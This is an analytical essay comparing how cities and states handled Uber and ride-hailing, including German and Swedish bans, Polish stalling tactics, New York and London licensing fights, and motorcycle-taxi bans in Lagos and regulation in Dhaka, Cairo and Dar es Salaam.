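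Germany and Sweden differed less from each other than either did from the United States, because both got rid of unlicensed drivers and most American cities kept them. The theories about types of capitalism and electoral systems fit that outcome in all three countries. Thelen calls the United States the only rich democracy where the unlicensed service survived, but Toronto licensed it in 2016. Canada fits the theories too, since it is also a liberal market economy that elects one member per district. Three countries are too few to rule these theories out as part of the explanation.

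Valdez offers a better version of the argument from prior regulation. She looks at the rules for private-hire cars rather than those for taxis, because Uber turned to private-hire cars when it could not use unlicensed drivers. New York had no cap on them, Madrid allowed one for every 30 taxis, and Berlin made them return to base after each trip. Uber grew most in New York and least in Berlin, as she expected.

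She classes Berlin's rules as strict partly because Uber could not make its private-hire service work there, so her measure of the supposed cause includes some of the outcome. Her comparison also cannot explain why other American cities accepted unlicensed drivers and Germany did not, because New York never accepted them either. Private-hire rules are more useful for explaining how large Uber could become once it had to operate legally.

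### Did it matter that they acted early?

In a 2017 talk, Thelen said that once a service is extremely popular, it is very difficult to roll back, according to ASU Now's *Uber a 'shared shock' around the world that created a perfect experiment*. This is the same idea as platform power, and Germany fits it well. The legal attack began within weeks of UberPop's launch, few people came to rely on the service, and no large group of riders defended it.

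The Swedish case suggests that speed was not essential. Uber had more time to build a following there and ran a small social media campaign in Stockholm from 2013, but UberPop still ended. Swedish riders had less to lose because they could keep using Uber with licensed drivers. In the United States, early resistance was not enough in Philadelphia or Las Vegas.

Spain may be the most informative comparison. Uber launched UberPop in Barcelona in April 2014 and in Madrid that September. By December, a Madrid court had blocked the app nationwide in a case brought by the city's taxi association, as Valdez recounts. The taxi trade won as quickly as in Germany, and it did not need a national plaintiff. Both countries had a national transport law and a judge willing to apply it everywhere. Acting early probably works best when a single decision covers the whole market, because the platform then cannot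 build support in another city and return.

Timing also makes it hard to test Thelen's main claim. Many German benefits depend on having an employer, as American ones do, so the status of Uber's drivers could have become a major issue. Thelen says the courts shut UberPop down before it did. Tax came up in the Left party's twelve questions to the government in September 2014, but it never became central. The German dispute may have been about unfair competition partly because it ended early, not only because of how German institutions work.

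Her newspaper data also stop in June 2016, just as Uber was trying again. The taxi associations had kept unlicensed drivers off German roads, but Uber returned to Berlin and Munich that year with licensed ones, and a later law legalised ride-hailing under certain conditions. Uber told the press that about 1,500 of Berlin's 8,000 taxi drivers worked with it, according to Valdez. It also found ways around the rules for private-hire cars. After Berlin courts ruled against its limousine service in 2015, Uber began emailing each booking to the hire-car firm and then sending it to the car about thirty seconds later, Taxi Times reported.

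## How riders and delay protected platforms: New York, London and Poland

Uber began operating in Poland with unlicensed drivers in 2014, the same year it launched UberPop in Germany. German courts stopped UberPop within a year, but in Poland Uber kept growing until 2020, when it came under a law much milder than the infrastructure ministry's first proposal.

Mazur and Serafin (2022), in *Stalling the State*, argue that Uber survived its first years in Poland by slowing officials down. Platform power cannot explain its survival then, because it had few riders for politicians to offend. Mazur and Serafin call Uber's methods stalling strategies, meaning actions that delay the enforcement or adoption of rules while the company gains users. Their evidence comes from court rulings, parliamentary debates, press reports and the trials of Uber drivers that they observed in Cracow between November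 2016 and June 2017.

American cities were often slow to act as well. Marxist Sociology Blog's *We Break It, You Buy It* (2022) describes a study in which almost half the cities took no action when Uber entered illegally. Cities responded more strongly if drivers protested, existing laws were stronger or Uber arrived later. Later arrival may have mattered because officials had already watched Uber elsewhere and were less likely to be caught by surprise.

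### Five ways to gain time in Poland

Uber started by denying that it was in the transport business, a strategy that Mazur and Serafin call reinventing classifications. It registered its Polish company as a seller of online advertising and, a few weeks later, as a business consultancy. The denial helped because Polish transport law placed its duties on drivers and had no category for a company that passed bookings to them. The infrastructure ministry, the road transport inspectorate and officials in Cracow all rejected Uber's description of itself. But in April 2016 the competition office praised Uber and saw no need for the state to intervene, and the finance ministry cited this when it argued for looser rules.

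The drivers still needed licences, so cities could fine them. In 2016 Cracow began sting operations in which officials booked rides through the app. Uber deactivated the officials' accounts and restricted their credit cards, and the small office responsible had to order new cards. Uber also sent the city public information requests asking which clerk had taken a given ride, who owned the phone and what the card numbers were. Labour inspectors had similar trouble with the local firms that recruited and paid Uber's drivers. Some firms were not at their registered address, and others no longer employed anyone on the day of the inspection. Mazur and Serafin describe all this as stealing time from "street-level bureaucrats", the officials who apply rules in person.

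Uber dragged out court proceedings too. It advised drivers to reject their fines, which forced the city to take each case to court, and it paid for their lawyers although it was not a party to the cases. In the trials that Mazur and Serafin watched, the driver's lawyer would ask the court to find out from Uber Poland whether the driver had been paid for the ride. The judge adjourned the case until the company replied, eventually, that it was only an advertising business. The request added several weeks. Judges granted it every time the researchers saw it made, though in another case a judge refused, having concluded that its only purpose was to prolong the trial. Drivers who lost could appeal, which added further delay.

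A conviction in Cracow affected only one driver, and Uber could recruit another while the case went on, whereas the Frankfurt order bound Uber itself. But *Contesting the Digital Economy* (Serafin 2019) argues that the Cracow trials influenced a wider public struggle over whether Uber was legitimate.

The fourth strategy was to delay new rules. In September 2017 the infrastructure ministry proposed a law that would cover intermediaries such as Uber and let the state block an app that broke it. Cities could still require drivers to pass an exam on local geography and law. Many of Uber's drivers would have struggled with this exam because they were recent immigrants who relied on satellite navigation. Uber said it agreed new rules were necessary but asked for more dialogue and warned that strict rules would soon be out of date. Parliament did not pass a law until April 2019.

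Uber was then slow to comply. The draft had given companies 30 days to prepare, but Uber and several other organisations asked for longer, and the final law gave them 90. Uber missed the April 2020 deadline for intermediaries to register, but a pandemic law moved the deadline to 30 September, and the company complied then. In the meantime, it gave drivers a new contract stating that Uber did not provide transport or act as an agent for it, which contradicted the new law.

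### Officials who wanted the delay

Part of the Polish government was happy to wait. Jarosław Gowin, a deputy prime minister, compared the infrastructure ministry to the Luddites. As justice minister in 2012, he had tried to deregulate taxis but gave up after drivers protested. By blocking the ministry's proposal five years later, he could open the market to unlicensed drivers without another fight with the taxi trade. Mateusz Morawiecki, then the finance minister, also sided with Uber, arguing that it made better use of scarce labour.

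The United States also intervened. In October 2018, a week after the ministry put forward a new draft, the American ambassador warned the minister in a letter that the law would harm investment and relations between the two countries. She added by hand, "please don't make such a far reaching mistake". The letter later leaked to the press.

Poland's April 2019 law, which the press called "lex Uber", confirmed that drivers needed a licence. But it abolished the local exam in large cities and let drivers use an app instead of a taximeter. Taxi drivers won the licensing rule they had wanted, but with easier conditions that Uber's drivers could meet.

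Uber had meanwhile grown, reporting 350,000 Polish users in late 2016 and 4.5 million in 2021. Both figures count anyone who had used the app even once, so they overstate how many people depended on it. According to Poland's statistics office, 11.2% of people in large cities used the service in 2017. As Uber grew, its arguments changed. Before 2017 it tended to emphasise its users' characteristics, such as being well educated and likely to vote, but from 2017 it emphasised how many users it had.

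Mazur and Serafin show how each delay worked, but their evidence that delay caused Uber's success is weaker. They chose Poland because Uber had grown there despite the law, and they acknowledge that the theory still needs cases in which stalling failed. Germany may be one, since Uber tried some of the same methods there. Friendly ministers may also explain Uber's success in Poland. A deputy prime minister and the finance minister opposed the 2017 proposal, so it might have stalled without any effort by Uber. Mazur and Serafin don't settle how much stalling depends on such allies, though they cite California's struggle to enforce its labour law against Uber as a sign that stalling can work without them.

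### What the Uber Files revealed

In July 2022 a leak of more than 124,000 Uber documents gave a much fuller picture of how the company dealt with officials. The documents covered 2013 to 2017, when Uber spread across Europe. Davies, Goodley and colleagues (2022) reported on the leak for the Guardian in *Uber broke laws, duped police and secretly lobbied governments, leak reveals*. The Guardian shared the documents with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and other media.

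Some of the documents describe obstruction like that faced by officials in Cracow. Executives used a "kill switch" to cut offices off from company servers during raids in at least six countries, according to ICIJ (2022). Travis Kalanick, then chief executive, personally ordered its use as police arrived at the Amsterdam office. The documents also show that senior staff knew the company was breaking the law. While the governments of Thailand and India were trying to shut the service down, Uber's head of global communications told a colleague that the company was simply illegal, ICIJ reported.

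Davies and colleagues reported, from other documents, that Emmanuel Macron secretly helped Uber's lobbying in France and that the company tried to lobby Joe Biden, Olaf Scholz and George Osborne. According to a BBC article carried by Citi Newsroom, Neelie Kroes, a former European commissioner, also gave Uber extensive help, and the company spent $90 million a year on lobbying and public relations. Valdez puts Uber's spending on lobbying the European Union in 2017 at almost €900,000. The two figures cover different activities, but the gap suggests that studies based on declared lobbying miss most of the effort. Uber responded that its past behaviour was out of line with its present values.

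Private lobbying is useful to a company with few riders because a minister may help it for reasons other than rider support, such as wanting to look modern or to deregulate taxis. But the leak shows what Uber attempted more clearly than what it achieved. UberPop closed in Spain, Germany and Sweden during the years the documents cover, and an attempt to enter Russia through allies of Vladimir Putin failed. Access to politicians was evidently not enough to save an unlicensed service, although it may have delayed its closure in some places.

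### New York in 2015: riders as a lobby

By 2015 Uber had many riders in New York, which it had lacked in its first years in Poland. The city had gained about 25,000 hire cars since 2011, 20,000 of them Uber's. Mayor Bill de Blasio and the city council proposed capping the number of these cars, which would have slowed Uber's growth.

Uber responded by adding a "de Blasio" option to its app, which showed the longer waits and fewer cars that Uber said the cap would bring. Riders saw this while they were looking for a car, when a longer wait was easiest to imagine. The Benton Institute's *The Uber-ization of Activism* summarises a commentary from the time, which argued that the option surprised the mayor more than Uber's advertising and lobbying did.

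Uber also had allies among civil-rights organisations, according to Valdez. Yellow cabs rarely took passengers outside Manhattan, partly because of racial and class bias. Uber's drivers had to accept most requests without first seeing who the passenger was or where the trip would end. The cap could therefore look like an attack on neighbourhoods that taxis had neglected.

The city backed down and agreed to study traffic first. The Nation's *Uber Wins a Battle With New York, Now It's War* reported that the council had shelved the cap for at least four months, but the city did not impose one for three years. By July 2017 Uber was providing 289,000 trips a day, more than the yellow taxis' 277,000. By February 2018 New York had about 100,000 hire cars. About two-thirds of them worked with Uber, more than three times as many as in 2015.

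This episode is probably the best-known example of platform power, but it is unclear how much the riders contributed. Uber used the app, advertisements, lobbyists and its civil-rights allies at the same time, and any of them may have swayed the decision. Uber also won only a delay, much like the ones it won in Poland.

### New York in 2018: the drivers' side of the argument

The city tried again in July 2018 and succeeded. It stopped issuing most new hire-car licences for a year and set a minimum pay rate for drivers of about $17 an hour, an average rise of 22.5%. Uber also had to report the length and cost of each trip, the driver's earnings and its own commission. New York was the first large American city to limit ride-hailing cars and the first to set minimum pay for their drivers. It has since extended the limit.

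Uber had far more riders in 2018 than in 2015 and spent almost $1 million on lobbying, yet it did worse, so rider numbers alone do not explain its power. Seidl (2020), in *The politics of platform capitalism*, attributes the different results to coalitions. He uses discourse network analysis, which records who publicly supports or opposes each argument and links people and groups that take the same position. The clusters that form are coalitions, and their members' shared arguments help to explain what holds them together. Seidl concludes that attempts to regulate Uber succeeded or failed depending on who could mobilise a broad coalition, and that the stories told about the company affected who joined.

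In 2015 Uber argued that a cap would hurt the people who relied on it. The main change in 2018 was that the city built its campaign around the working and living conditions of Uber's own drivers, and argued that the lack of rules was hurting them. Uber could no longer claim to speak for both its riders and its drivers.

Low pay was also a better issue than traffic for uniting the critics. Few people will campaign for slightly faster streets, and Uber's drivers had no special reason to. But drivers of yellow cabs and app cars both lose fares when more cars compete for the same passengers, so a limit on new cars could help both groups. The limit also addressed the complaint about traffic. In Stigler's terms, many Uber drivers had become incumbents, since they already had licences and stood to gain if the city closed entry to others.

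Riders also had less to fear from the cap in 2018 than in 2015. In 2015, limiting Uber's fast-growing fleet of 20,000 cars would have left many people with longer future waits than they expected. By 2018 the service already covered the city, and the new law left the existing cars on the road. It also let Uber request more permits to serve neglected neighbourhoods, which weakened the strongest objection from its civil-rights allies. Seidl's method is less suited to measuring such effects, because it maps what people said in public. A coalition may look broader partly because the proposal has become easier to support.

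### Dependence, and compliance under protest

Valdez attributes Uber's influence to what she calls infrastructural power. Culpepper and Thelen concentrate on riders, but she points out that drivers, other businesses and public bodies can also come to depend on a platform. The more of them depend on it, the more people a new restriction will affect. Private-hire rules matter in her account because they limit how far this dependence can spread. In Madrid, Uber had less than 10% of the market, and in April 2018 the government strengthened its cap on private-hire cars against the company's wishes.

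New York is a difficult case for this theory, because Uber was most widely used there and still lost in 2018. Valdez replies that the city turned Uber's infrastructural power against it, since drivers' dependence on the company was a reason to regulate their pay. This is plausible, but if so, dependence raises the stakes for both sides and we cannot use it to predict which will win. Seidl's account of coalitions is more useful for that. Valdez describes the New York rules as light, and they left Uber as the largest company in the market.

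Valdez's other main idea is "contentious compliance", in which a company changes just enough to stay in a market while still fighting the rules. Uber rushed to register drivers before the 2018 law took effect, then recruited people who already had licences. It also challenged the rules in court and limited how many drivers could log on at once. Valdez interprets the limit as a way to undercut the new minimum pay. In Madrid, private-hire licences rose by 80% between January 2017 and May 2018, despite the cap.

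A company behaves like this when leaving would lose it too much business. Valdez cites Collier and colleagues, who found that Uber threatened to leave both Houston and Austin over new rules but left only Austin, which has about half as many people. Uber eventually accepted even the rules it most disliked in its largest markets. A regulator in a very large city can therefore ask for more than a small city's regulator can, if it has a credible way to refuse the company permission to operate.

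### London refuses Uber twice

London was one of Uber's five largest markets, according to *Not Fit and Proper* (Meyer, 2019). Uber's drivers there had private-hire licences, and Uber itself needed an operator's licence from Transport for London, the city's transport authority. To get one, it had to be a "fit and proper person", a legal test that also applies to companies. The table follows the chronology in Westminster Magistrates' Court (2020) and *The Queen on the Application of UCG v Westminster Magistrates' Court* (Burnett and Supperstone, 2019).

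| Date | Decision | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | Licence for five years | Transport for London |
| May 2017 | Licence for four months, during an investigation | Transport for London |
| September 2017 | Refusal | Transport for London |
| June 2018 | Licence for 15 months | Magistrates' court |
| September 2019 | Licence for two months, during further checks | Transport for London |
| November 2019 | Refusal | Transport for London |
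| September 2020 | Licence for 18 months | Magistrates' court |

Uber's *Appellant's Skeleton Argument* (2018), its written case for the first appeal, reports that the company had about 300 drivers in London at the end of 2012 and about 48,000 by February 2018. Almost 3.6 million people took a trip in one twelve-week period in 2018, according to the same document. So when Transport for London first refused to renew the licence, millions of people were using Uber.

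The authority gave three main reasons in 2017. It accused Uber of misleading officials in 2014 about how it accepted bookings. It also said Uber had not been open enough about Greyball, software that could hide its cars from officials in other countries who were trying to catch illegal drivers. Finally, it said the company had behaved irresponsibly on public safety, including in how it reported alleged crimes by drivers to the police.

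Uber first tried the approach that had worked in New York. It accused the authority of having "caved in" to special interests, according to *Chief Magistrate grants Uber London probationary licence* (2018), published by Brick Court Chambers, whose barristers represented the authority. Uber also launched a petition. Mazur and Serafin report that more than 600,000 people signed it, while Uber put the number at almost a million.

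The petition did not restore the licence, and the mayor, Sadiq Khan, continued to support the refusal. By the time of the appeal in June 2018, Uber had told the court that the refusal was justified and that it regretted the campaign. The petition is better evidence of how many people liked the service than of their influence over the decision, although Mazur and Serafin cite it as an example of platform power. A magistrate had to decide whether the company was fit to hold a licence, which did not depend on how many people had signed.

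The rules of the appeal helped Uber far more. The court considered the application afresh and decided whether the company was fit and proper on the day of the hearing. Uber could therefore admit that it had deserved to lose its licence and still win if it had since improved. It appointed an independent chair, changed its management and introduced 24-hour telephone support, limits on drivers' hours and a better system for reporting crimes. ITPro's *Uber granted a 15-month licence to operate in London* lists some of these changes. Uber also agreed to independent checks on whether its new procedures worked. Transport for London took a neutral position, and the chief magistrate granted a licence for 15 months instead of the usual five years.

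During those 15 months the authority learned that unauthorised drivers had been using other drivers' accounts. A fault in the app let them replace the account holder's photograph with their own. Uber's audits eventually found 24 such drivers, who had carried passengers on 14,788 trips. Twelve drivers had also worked without the right insurance in 2018. The authority refused the licence again in November 2019. Uber said it would appeal on behalf of the 3.5 million riders and 45,000 drivers who "depend on Uber", HuffPost reported in *Uber Loses License To Operate In London Over Safety Concerns*.

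Uber won the second appeal much as it had won the first. It offered little defence of its earlier conduct, and two consultancies confirmed that it had fixed the weaknesses in how it managed software changes. The judge found that Uber had mishandled the photograph fraud but had not tried to hide it. He gave the company's size little weight in its favour. Bad cases might be a small proportion of so many trips, he wrote, but a business of that scale brought greater risks and needed stronger safeguards.

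### A ban or a bargaining tool?

London twice refused Uber a licence, which would normally ban a service, but Uber could lawfully keep operating while it appealed. Transport for London's *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper* (2019) explained that an operator may continue until it has exhausted its appeals. Uber ran for about nine months after the first refusal and ten months after the second. In Germany, by contrast, the threat of large fines kept drivers away from UberPop even before the final ruling.

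The refusals still put pressure on Uber. If it had lost its final appeal, it would have had to stop operating in London, and it could not have made up for that loss by growing elsewhere. In its 2019 announcement, Transport for London noted that Uber might make changes before the hearing to show that it was fit and proper. Whatever the authority intended, its refusal in effect required Uber to change by the hearing.

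Uber met much of that demand. Its recorded breaches of the regulations fell from 55 in the third quarter of 2018 to four in the second quarter of 2020. The short licences kept Uber under pressure because it had to prove itself again within months instead of years. Uber also paid the authority's legal costs both times, including £374,770 in 2020.

The refusals were not the only reason Uber changed. The Mayor of London (2018) said the first refusal had forced Uber to overhaul its operations worldwide, but the month before it, the company had already appointed a new global chief executive and promised changes in London. Its programme to eliminate regulatory breaches began in February 2019, nine months before the second refusal. Uber may have made some of these changes in response to the authority's investigations, which were under way before either refusal. The chair of Uber's London board accepted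 in court that some changes had been reactions to the regulator.

London's taxi drivers gained much less than the regulator did. The concessions made Uber safer, but they did not limit the number of its cars or raise its fares. The United Cabbies Group, which represents drivers, challenged the 2018 licence in the High Court. It argued that the magistrate was biased because of her husband's business links to an investor in Uber, and that she had granted a kind of trial licence that did not exist in law. The court dismissed the case in February 2019. An article in TaxiPoint (2018) complained that Uber had admitted its wrongdoing under oath and that nobody had done anything about it.

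The taxi association's barristers, Gouriet and Holland, made a stronger objection after the second appeal. In *Uber and the fit and proper person test*, they pointed out that Uber had committed a series of serious breaches while on probation. The court accepted this evidence but again asked whether the company had since put things right. Under that test, Transport for London could make Uber improve by refusing its licence, but it would struggle to remove a company that kept fixing its problems before each hearing.

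## Bans where most transport is informal: Lagos, Cairo, Dar es Salaam, Johannesburg and Dhaka

London could refuse Uber a licence because every private-hire operator in the city needed one. In many African and Asian cities, incumbents themselves often work without valid licences. Their minibuses, motorcycle taxis and similar services, known as informal transport, spread across Africa from the 1980s as governments cut investment in public transport and deregulated it, according to the Africa Research Institute. *More than 250 taxi drivers found operating without proper licencing* (Scott, 2026) reported that South African officers had found 255 minibus taxis without valid licences.

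Incumbents like these cannot easily complain that a platform breaks rules they follow themselves. The police can also find a reason to stop many drivers, so enforcement depends heavily on whom they choose to stop and how long they continue.

| City | Who sought the restriction | Who enforced it | What happened to the workers | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagos | The state government, citing accidents and crime | Police and a state task force | Riders lost income and motorcycles; app firms stopped carrying passengers | Ban in force but widely defied |
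| Cairo | 42 taxi drivers, in court | Nobody for long, because a second court suspended the ruling | App drivers could keep working | Legal since 2018–19, with no later ban known |
| Dar es Salaam | The regulator, after complaints from Uber's own drivers | The regulator | Drivers kept more of each fare, but Uber left | Uber left again in January |
| Johannesburg | Minibus and metered-taxi operators | Some operators, by violence | Attackers killed and injured app drivers | Legal with an operating licence |
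| Dhaka | The transport regulator | Nobody | App drivers kept working | Licensed, with no later ban known |

### Announcing a ban and applying one

Goodfellow's *Taming the "Rogue" Sector* (2015) compares motorcycle taxis in Kampala and Kigali, the capitals of Uganda and Rwanda. In the early 2000s both cities had thousands of them and little effective control over them, and both introduced permits, taxes and helmet rules. Goodfellow uses the sociologist Michael Mann's distinction between the power to give an order and the power to enforce it. Mann illustrated it with *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Red Queen can order Alice's beheading but would need the second kind of power to hunt her down and carry it out.

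Uganda's government had mainly the first kind. Police in Kampala fined drivers 60,000 to 80,000 shillings for missing helmets or documents, but often let them go for a bribe of about 30,000. In December 2006 the city began collecting a fee worth about 3% of a driver's monthly earnings. The scheme was working until President Yoweri Museveni ordered an end to it seven months later. In February 2010 he backed a police crackdown on unsafe drivers, but the next month he told the police to stop. Goodfellow argues that Museveni intervened because he wanted the drivers' support in a city where the opposition controlled the council.

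Kigali banned all motorcycle taxis in 2006 and enforced the ban for two weeks. The drivers hardly protested, but passengers did, as did aid donors and the banks that had lent drivers the money for their motorcycles. The city then let 3,700 motorcycles back in, with every driver identifiable by a numbered jacket and helmet. By 2010 these drivers made up almost a tenth of the taxpayers registered with Rwanda's revenue authority.

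Goodfellow argues that Rwanda managed this because its drivers and officials believed the government meant what it said, whereas Ugandans had learned that the president might cancel a rule at any time. The size of Rwanda's bureaucracy does not explain the difference, since Uganda had more civil servants per head and was slightly richer. Rwanda also allowed much less political opposition, which Goodfellow regards as a secondary factor, but two cities are too few to separate its effect from those of the other factors.

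### Who could give permission in Lagos

Earlier Lagos administrations banned motorcycle taxis, known locally as okada, three times and failed each time, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Disorderliness as commercial motorcyclists invade restricted routes*. The Conversation's *Nigeria's okada motorcycles have a bad image, but banning them solves nothing* reports that more than 20 of Nigeria's 36 states restricted or banned them between 2010 and early 2016.

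Okada riders faced some regulation before the ban. They carried daily paper permits, pictured in National Geographic's *The daredevils who keep Lagos moving*, and the National Union of Road Transport Workers (NURTW) exercised much of the everyday control. TechCabal, an African technology news site, reported that anyone who wanted to carry passengers in Lagos had to join the union or at least work with it, and that riders without the right papers faced harassment from the union and local governments. The main incumbent organisation was therefore also something like a licensing office. *Informal urban governance and predatory politics in Africa* (Agbiboa, 2018) traces how the union tacitly absorbed the touts who worked the city's motor parks.

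Gokada, Max and ORide, whose apps matched passengers with motorcycle riders, threatened this arrangement because the union's hold depended on riders having no other organisation, and the firms gave them one. The unions first demanded ₦1,000 a day (about $2.75) for each of the firms' motorcycles. An anonymous source told Techpoint Africa that union members had sat in on a government meeting with the firms and dictated how the negotiations should go.

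In late 2019 the two sides settled on ₦500 a day, of which the NURTW and the Road Transport Employers' Association of Nigeria would each take ₦200 and the local government where the rider bought the ticket would take ₦100. Business Post reported that the state government acted as intermediary. Yet within days the police were pursuing the firms, TechCabal reported. A senior civil servant had also raised the idea of a licence. The rumoured price was ₦25 million, but Max's chief executive said in National Daily's *Okada ban* that he did not know whether the figure was official.

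On 27 January 2020 Lagos State announced that it would enforce a ban on motorcycles and three-wheeled taxis in six areas, including the business districts of Ikeja and Lagos Island. TechCabal's *ORide, MAX.ng, Gokada and others banned from major areas in Lagos* (2020) reported that the state security council had made the decision under a 2018 transport law. The firms had negotiated with the unions, but the unions could not protect them from the ban.

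There is little evidence that the unions asked for the ban. They earned money from tickets sold to motorcycle riders, which a ban would put at risk. The state gave accidents and crime as its reasons, and its information commissioner said it had not targeted the app firms.

The firms' investors could not stop the ban either. Max had put close to $10 million into Lagos, about half of it for small loans to motorcycle riders and other vehicle operators. Gokada and Max lobbied for a change after the ban began, according to BusinessLIVE's *Lagos okada ban leaves a transport gap and tired commuters* (2020). Responding to talk of lost investment, the information commissioner said that safety came first. Max then moved its business to Ibadan, Kano and other Nigerian cities, with its investors' support. The ban remained even after Max moved, although the threat to invest elsewhere is supposed to be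 a company's oldest source of political power.

### The companies left and the motorcycles came back

A year later, informal riders were working openly on the main roads of Lagos, even around the state government's offices, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Okada riders rule Lagos roads as Sanwo-Olu's ban grounds bike-hailing companies*. Of the app firms, Gokada and Max had moved into deliveries, and ORide's owner had closed it, blaming the pandemic and business conditions. The ban covered both entrants and incumbents, but it had removed the entrants and left many of the incumbents in place.

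The state's task force said it was seizing at least 250 motorcycles a week, or about 13,000 a year. Motorcycle taxis have provided income to hundreds of thousands of people in Lagos, according to The Conversation's *Traffic jams are overwhelming Africa's biggest city*. If 200,000 riders were working, the task force would have taken about one motorcycle in fifteen each year. The risk was higher on the restricted roads, but many riders evidently thought it worth taking.

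The firms were easier to police. Max had at least 1,000 motorcycles and tricycles, with a known owner and investors who expected it to operate lawfully. Uber had operated illegally in Poland, where drivers owned or rented the cars and each fine could take months in court. The Lagos task force could seize motorcycles on the spot, and it crushed many of them. Court delays would have helped a company little once it had lost its vehicles.

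Riders for the apps suffered more than the firms did. A former ORide rider told The Guardian Nigeria that he could not feed himself or his family after the ban. Passengers suffered too, and a disability campaigner told BusinessLIVE that disabled people were trapped without three-wheeled taxis because they could not fight their way onto packed buses.

In May 2022 a 38-year-old man was killed in a dispute over a fare, and motorbike taxi riders were the suspects. Governor Babajide Sanwo-Olu responded with a tougher ban from 1 June (Africanews, *Ban on motorbike taxi okada begins in Nigeria's Lagos*, 2022). The ban covered six areas, and the state added four more in September. The Conversation's article, by researchers who studied the ban, reports that middle-class voters appear to have lobbied to include some of these areas, probably because they disliked the noise.

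The same researchers surveyed 1,736 people across Lagos in 2022, and about 72% disagreed that the ban was in the public interest, although the government had claimed that most residents supported it. *Conflicting rationalities and okada riding business in Lagos* (Igudia, Olusanya and colleagues, 2023) adds that the state consulted the people affected too little. Sanwo-Olu still won re-election in 2023. A majority can dislike a ban without basing their votes on it, especially when no company is organising them as Uber organised its riders in New York.

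The 2022 ban worked at first in some districts, including Ogba, in the north of the city, where the riders disappeared. But enforcement needed officers on the street. When the state withdrew security agents from the restricted routes during the general elections, riders returned, Peoples Gazette reported. Ehigiator (2025), in *Sanwo-Olu*, found that riders had started coming back to Ogba for good in mid-2024 and were in full operation by early 2025. Residents said the riders now scattered whenever they heard the task force was coming.

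A security expert quoted by Ehigiator blamed long waits for buses, unemployment and tired enforcement, and said okada riders could disguise themselves in delivery uniforms. The state had promised replacements and launched 500 minibuses in May 2021, with a plan for 5,000, but researchers who visited in April 2023 saw hardly any. According to BusinessDay, the governor's transport adviser cited economic realities and the lack of other transport for the last part of a journey to explain why the ban had never covered the whole state.

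The ban is still in force after six years. The task force seized 278 motorcycles in one week of June 2026 (allAfrica, *Nigeria*, 2026) and 309 in an operation the next month (Akoni, *Lagos Taskforce impounds 309 motorcycles, demolishes illegal structures in security crackdown*, 2026). Both numbers are close to the weekly figure for 2021, and riders are still replacing the motorcycles they lose.

### Dhaka: illegal, popular and then licensed

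Lagos at least tried to apply its ban. Bangladesh declared Uber illegal almost as soon as it arrived and then let it carry on.

Uber launched in Dhaka on 22 November 2016. At the opening ceremony, the state minister for information technology praised it as part of the government's "Digital Bangladesh" programme, according to the Dhaka Tribune's *Uber ban an affront to Digital Bangladesh?* (2016). Two or three days later, the Bangladesh Road Transport Authority published a newspaper notice calling the service illegal. Future Startup's *What Will Uber Do Next In Dhaka?* (2016) dates the notice to 24 November, while the Dhaka Tribune dates it to the 25th.

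The regulator objected that Uber had no permission to run taxis and used private cars. A week earlier, one of the regulator's officials had told the Dhaka Tribune (2016) that admitting Uber would require a new provision in a draft transport law to let private vehicles do commercial work. The regulator was defending its own rules, and no taxi association seems to have prompted the notice. Meanwhile, another part of the government was celebrating Uber.

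It also had trouble finding anyone to punish. An official told The Daily Star (*Uber service illegal*) that his colleagues had looked for an Uber representative in Bangladesh and could not find one. He threatened a legal case if the service continued, which it did. The head of the committee set up to deal with Uber later admitted that he did not know how many cars it had because the company had refused to tell him, according to The Independent (Bangladesh).

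The same official said that the service was still illegal but that the regulator wanted to legalise it because so many people were happy with it. This is close to the platform power that Culpepper and Thelen describe, but Uber had time to acquire it without elaborate stalling because the state did not enforce its own notice. The regulator eventually granted Uber a certificate under guidelines written in 2017, according to The Business Standard's *Uber gets BRTA certificate*.

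The official's remaining worries were about identifying the vehicles and taxing them. A registered platform could help with both, and a state with poor transport records has particular reason to want that help.

### Cairo: legal in return for data

In Egypt that help became a condition of getting a licence. The dispute began much like the German one, with a lawsuit by taxi drivers. In February 2017, 42 of them sued Uber, its Dubai-based rival Careem and the Egyptian government. They argued that the companies were breaking a ban on using private cars commercially, according to Egypt Today's *Egypt's court annuls verdict banning Uber, Careem's operation* (2018). They also objected that one company had registered as a call centre and the other as an internet company.

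Cairo's licensed taxi drivers were notorious for tampering with their meters or pretending they were broken, according to the Associated Press' *Egyptian court rules Uber, Careem illegal; appeal expected* (2018). The apps were especially popular with women, who faced widespread sexual harassment, including from some taxi drivers. The taxi drivers still had a reasonable complaint, because their competitors did not pay the same taxes and fees or go through the same licensing.

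In March 2018 an Egyptian administrative court withdrew Uber's and Careem's permits. On 7 April another court suspended that ruling, so both companies could operate during their appeal, as Uber did in London. A month later, before the final judgment, parliament passed a law that legalised ride-hailing platforms, imposed new fees and required them to share data, according to Africanews' *Egypt enacts law to regulate Uber, introduces data sharing requirements* (2018). Egypt's highest administrative court lifted the original ban in February 2019, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Egypt's top administrative court lifts ban on Uber, Careem services*.

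Egypt's taxi drivers won in court nearly as decisively as Germany's, but the judgment lasted only a few weeks. German ministers mostly sided with the taxi trade, whereas Egypt's government stood to gain from the platforms. The new fees also let the government partly address the complaint about unequal costs.

Egypt's ride-sharing law required companies to keep user data for 180 days and give it to the authorities on request, according to The National's *Careem, Uber hail Egypt law regulating ride-sharing services*. A draft would have gone further, making companies keep their servers in Egypt and link their data to government bodies, according to a New York Times report summarised in IAPP's *Egypt aims for ride-sharing data localization law*. A researcher at the campaign group Privacy International said it was hard to see a legitimate reason for holding so much information on people's movements,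 unless it was for surveillance.

Sweden also wanted Uber's data, but to tax its drivers. Egypt's law covered the platforms' users, whose journey records can reveal where they live and whom they visit. Careem welcomed the law and praised the consultation behind it. The law suited a company facing a ban, since much of the privacy lost was its passengers'. Women who used the apps to avoid harassment in taxis had to accept that the state could ask the companies for records of their journeys.

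Platform data may be worth more to a government than any change in how drivers work. Mallett (2025), in *The plat-formalisation fallacy*, found that ride-hailing apps in Kampala connected informal motorcycle-taxi drivers to a company but did not meaningfully formalise their work. A government that licenses a platform gains a registered business that can keep records and pay fees, but the drivers may remain informal.

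### Dar es Salaam: a rule that needed no police

Tanzania's regulator made Uber leave Dar es Salaam without banning it or trying to catch its drivers. In March 2022 the Land Transport Regulatory Authority (LATRA) capped platforms' commission from drivers at 15% of the fare and set the fares itself. Uber suspended its service on 14 April. TanzaniaInvest's *Uber Suspends Tanzania Operations Because of New Fare Set by Regulator* reports that Uber's own drivers had complained about its charges, and does not mention the incumbent taxi trade.

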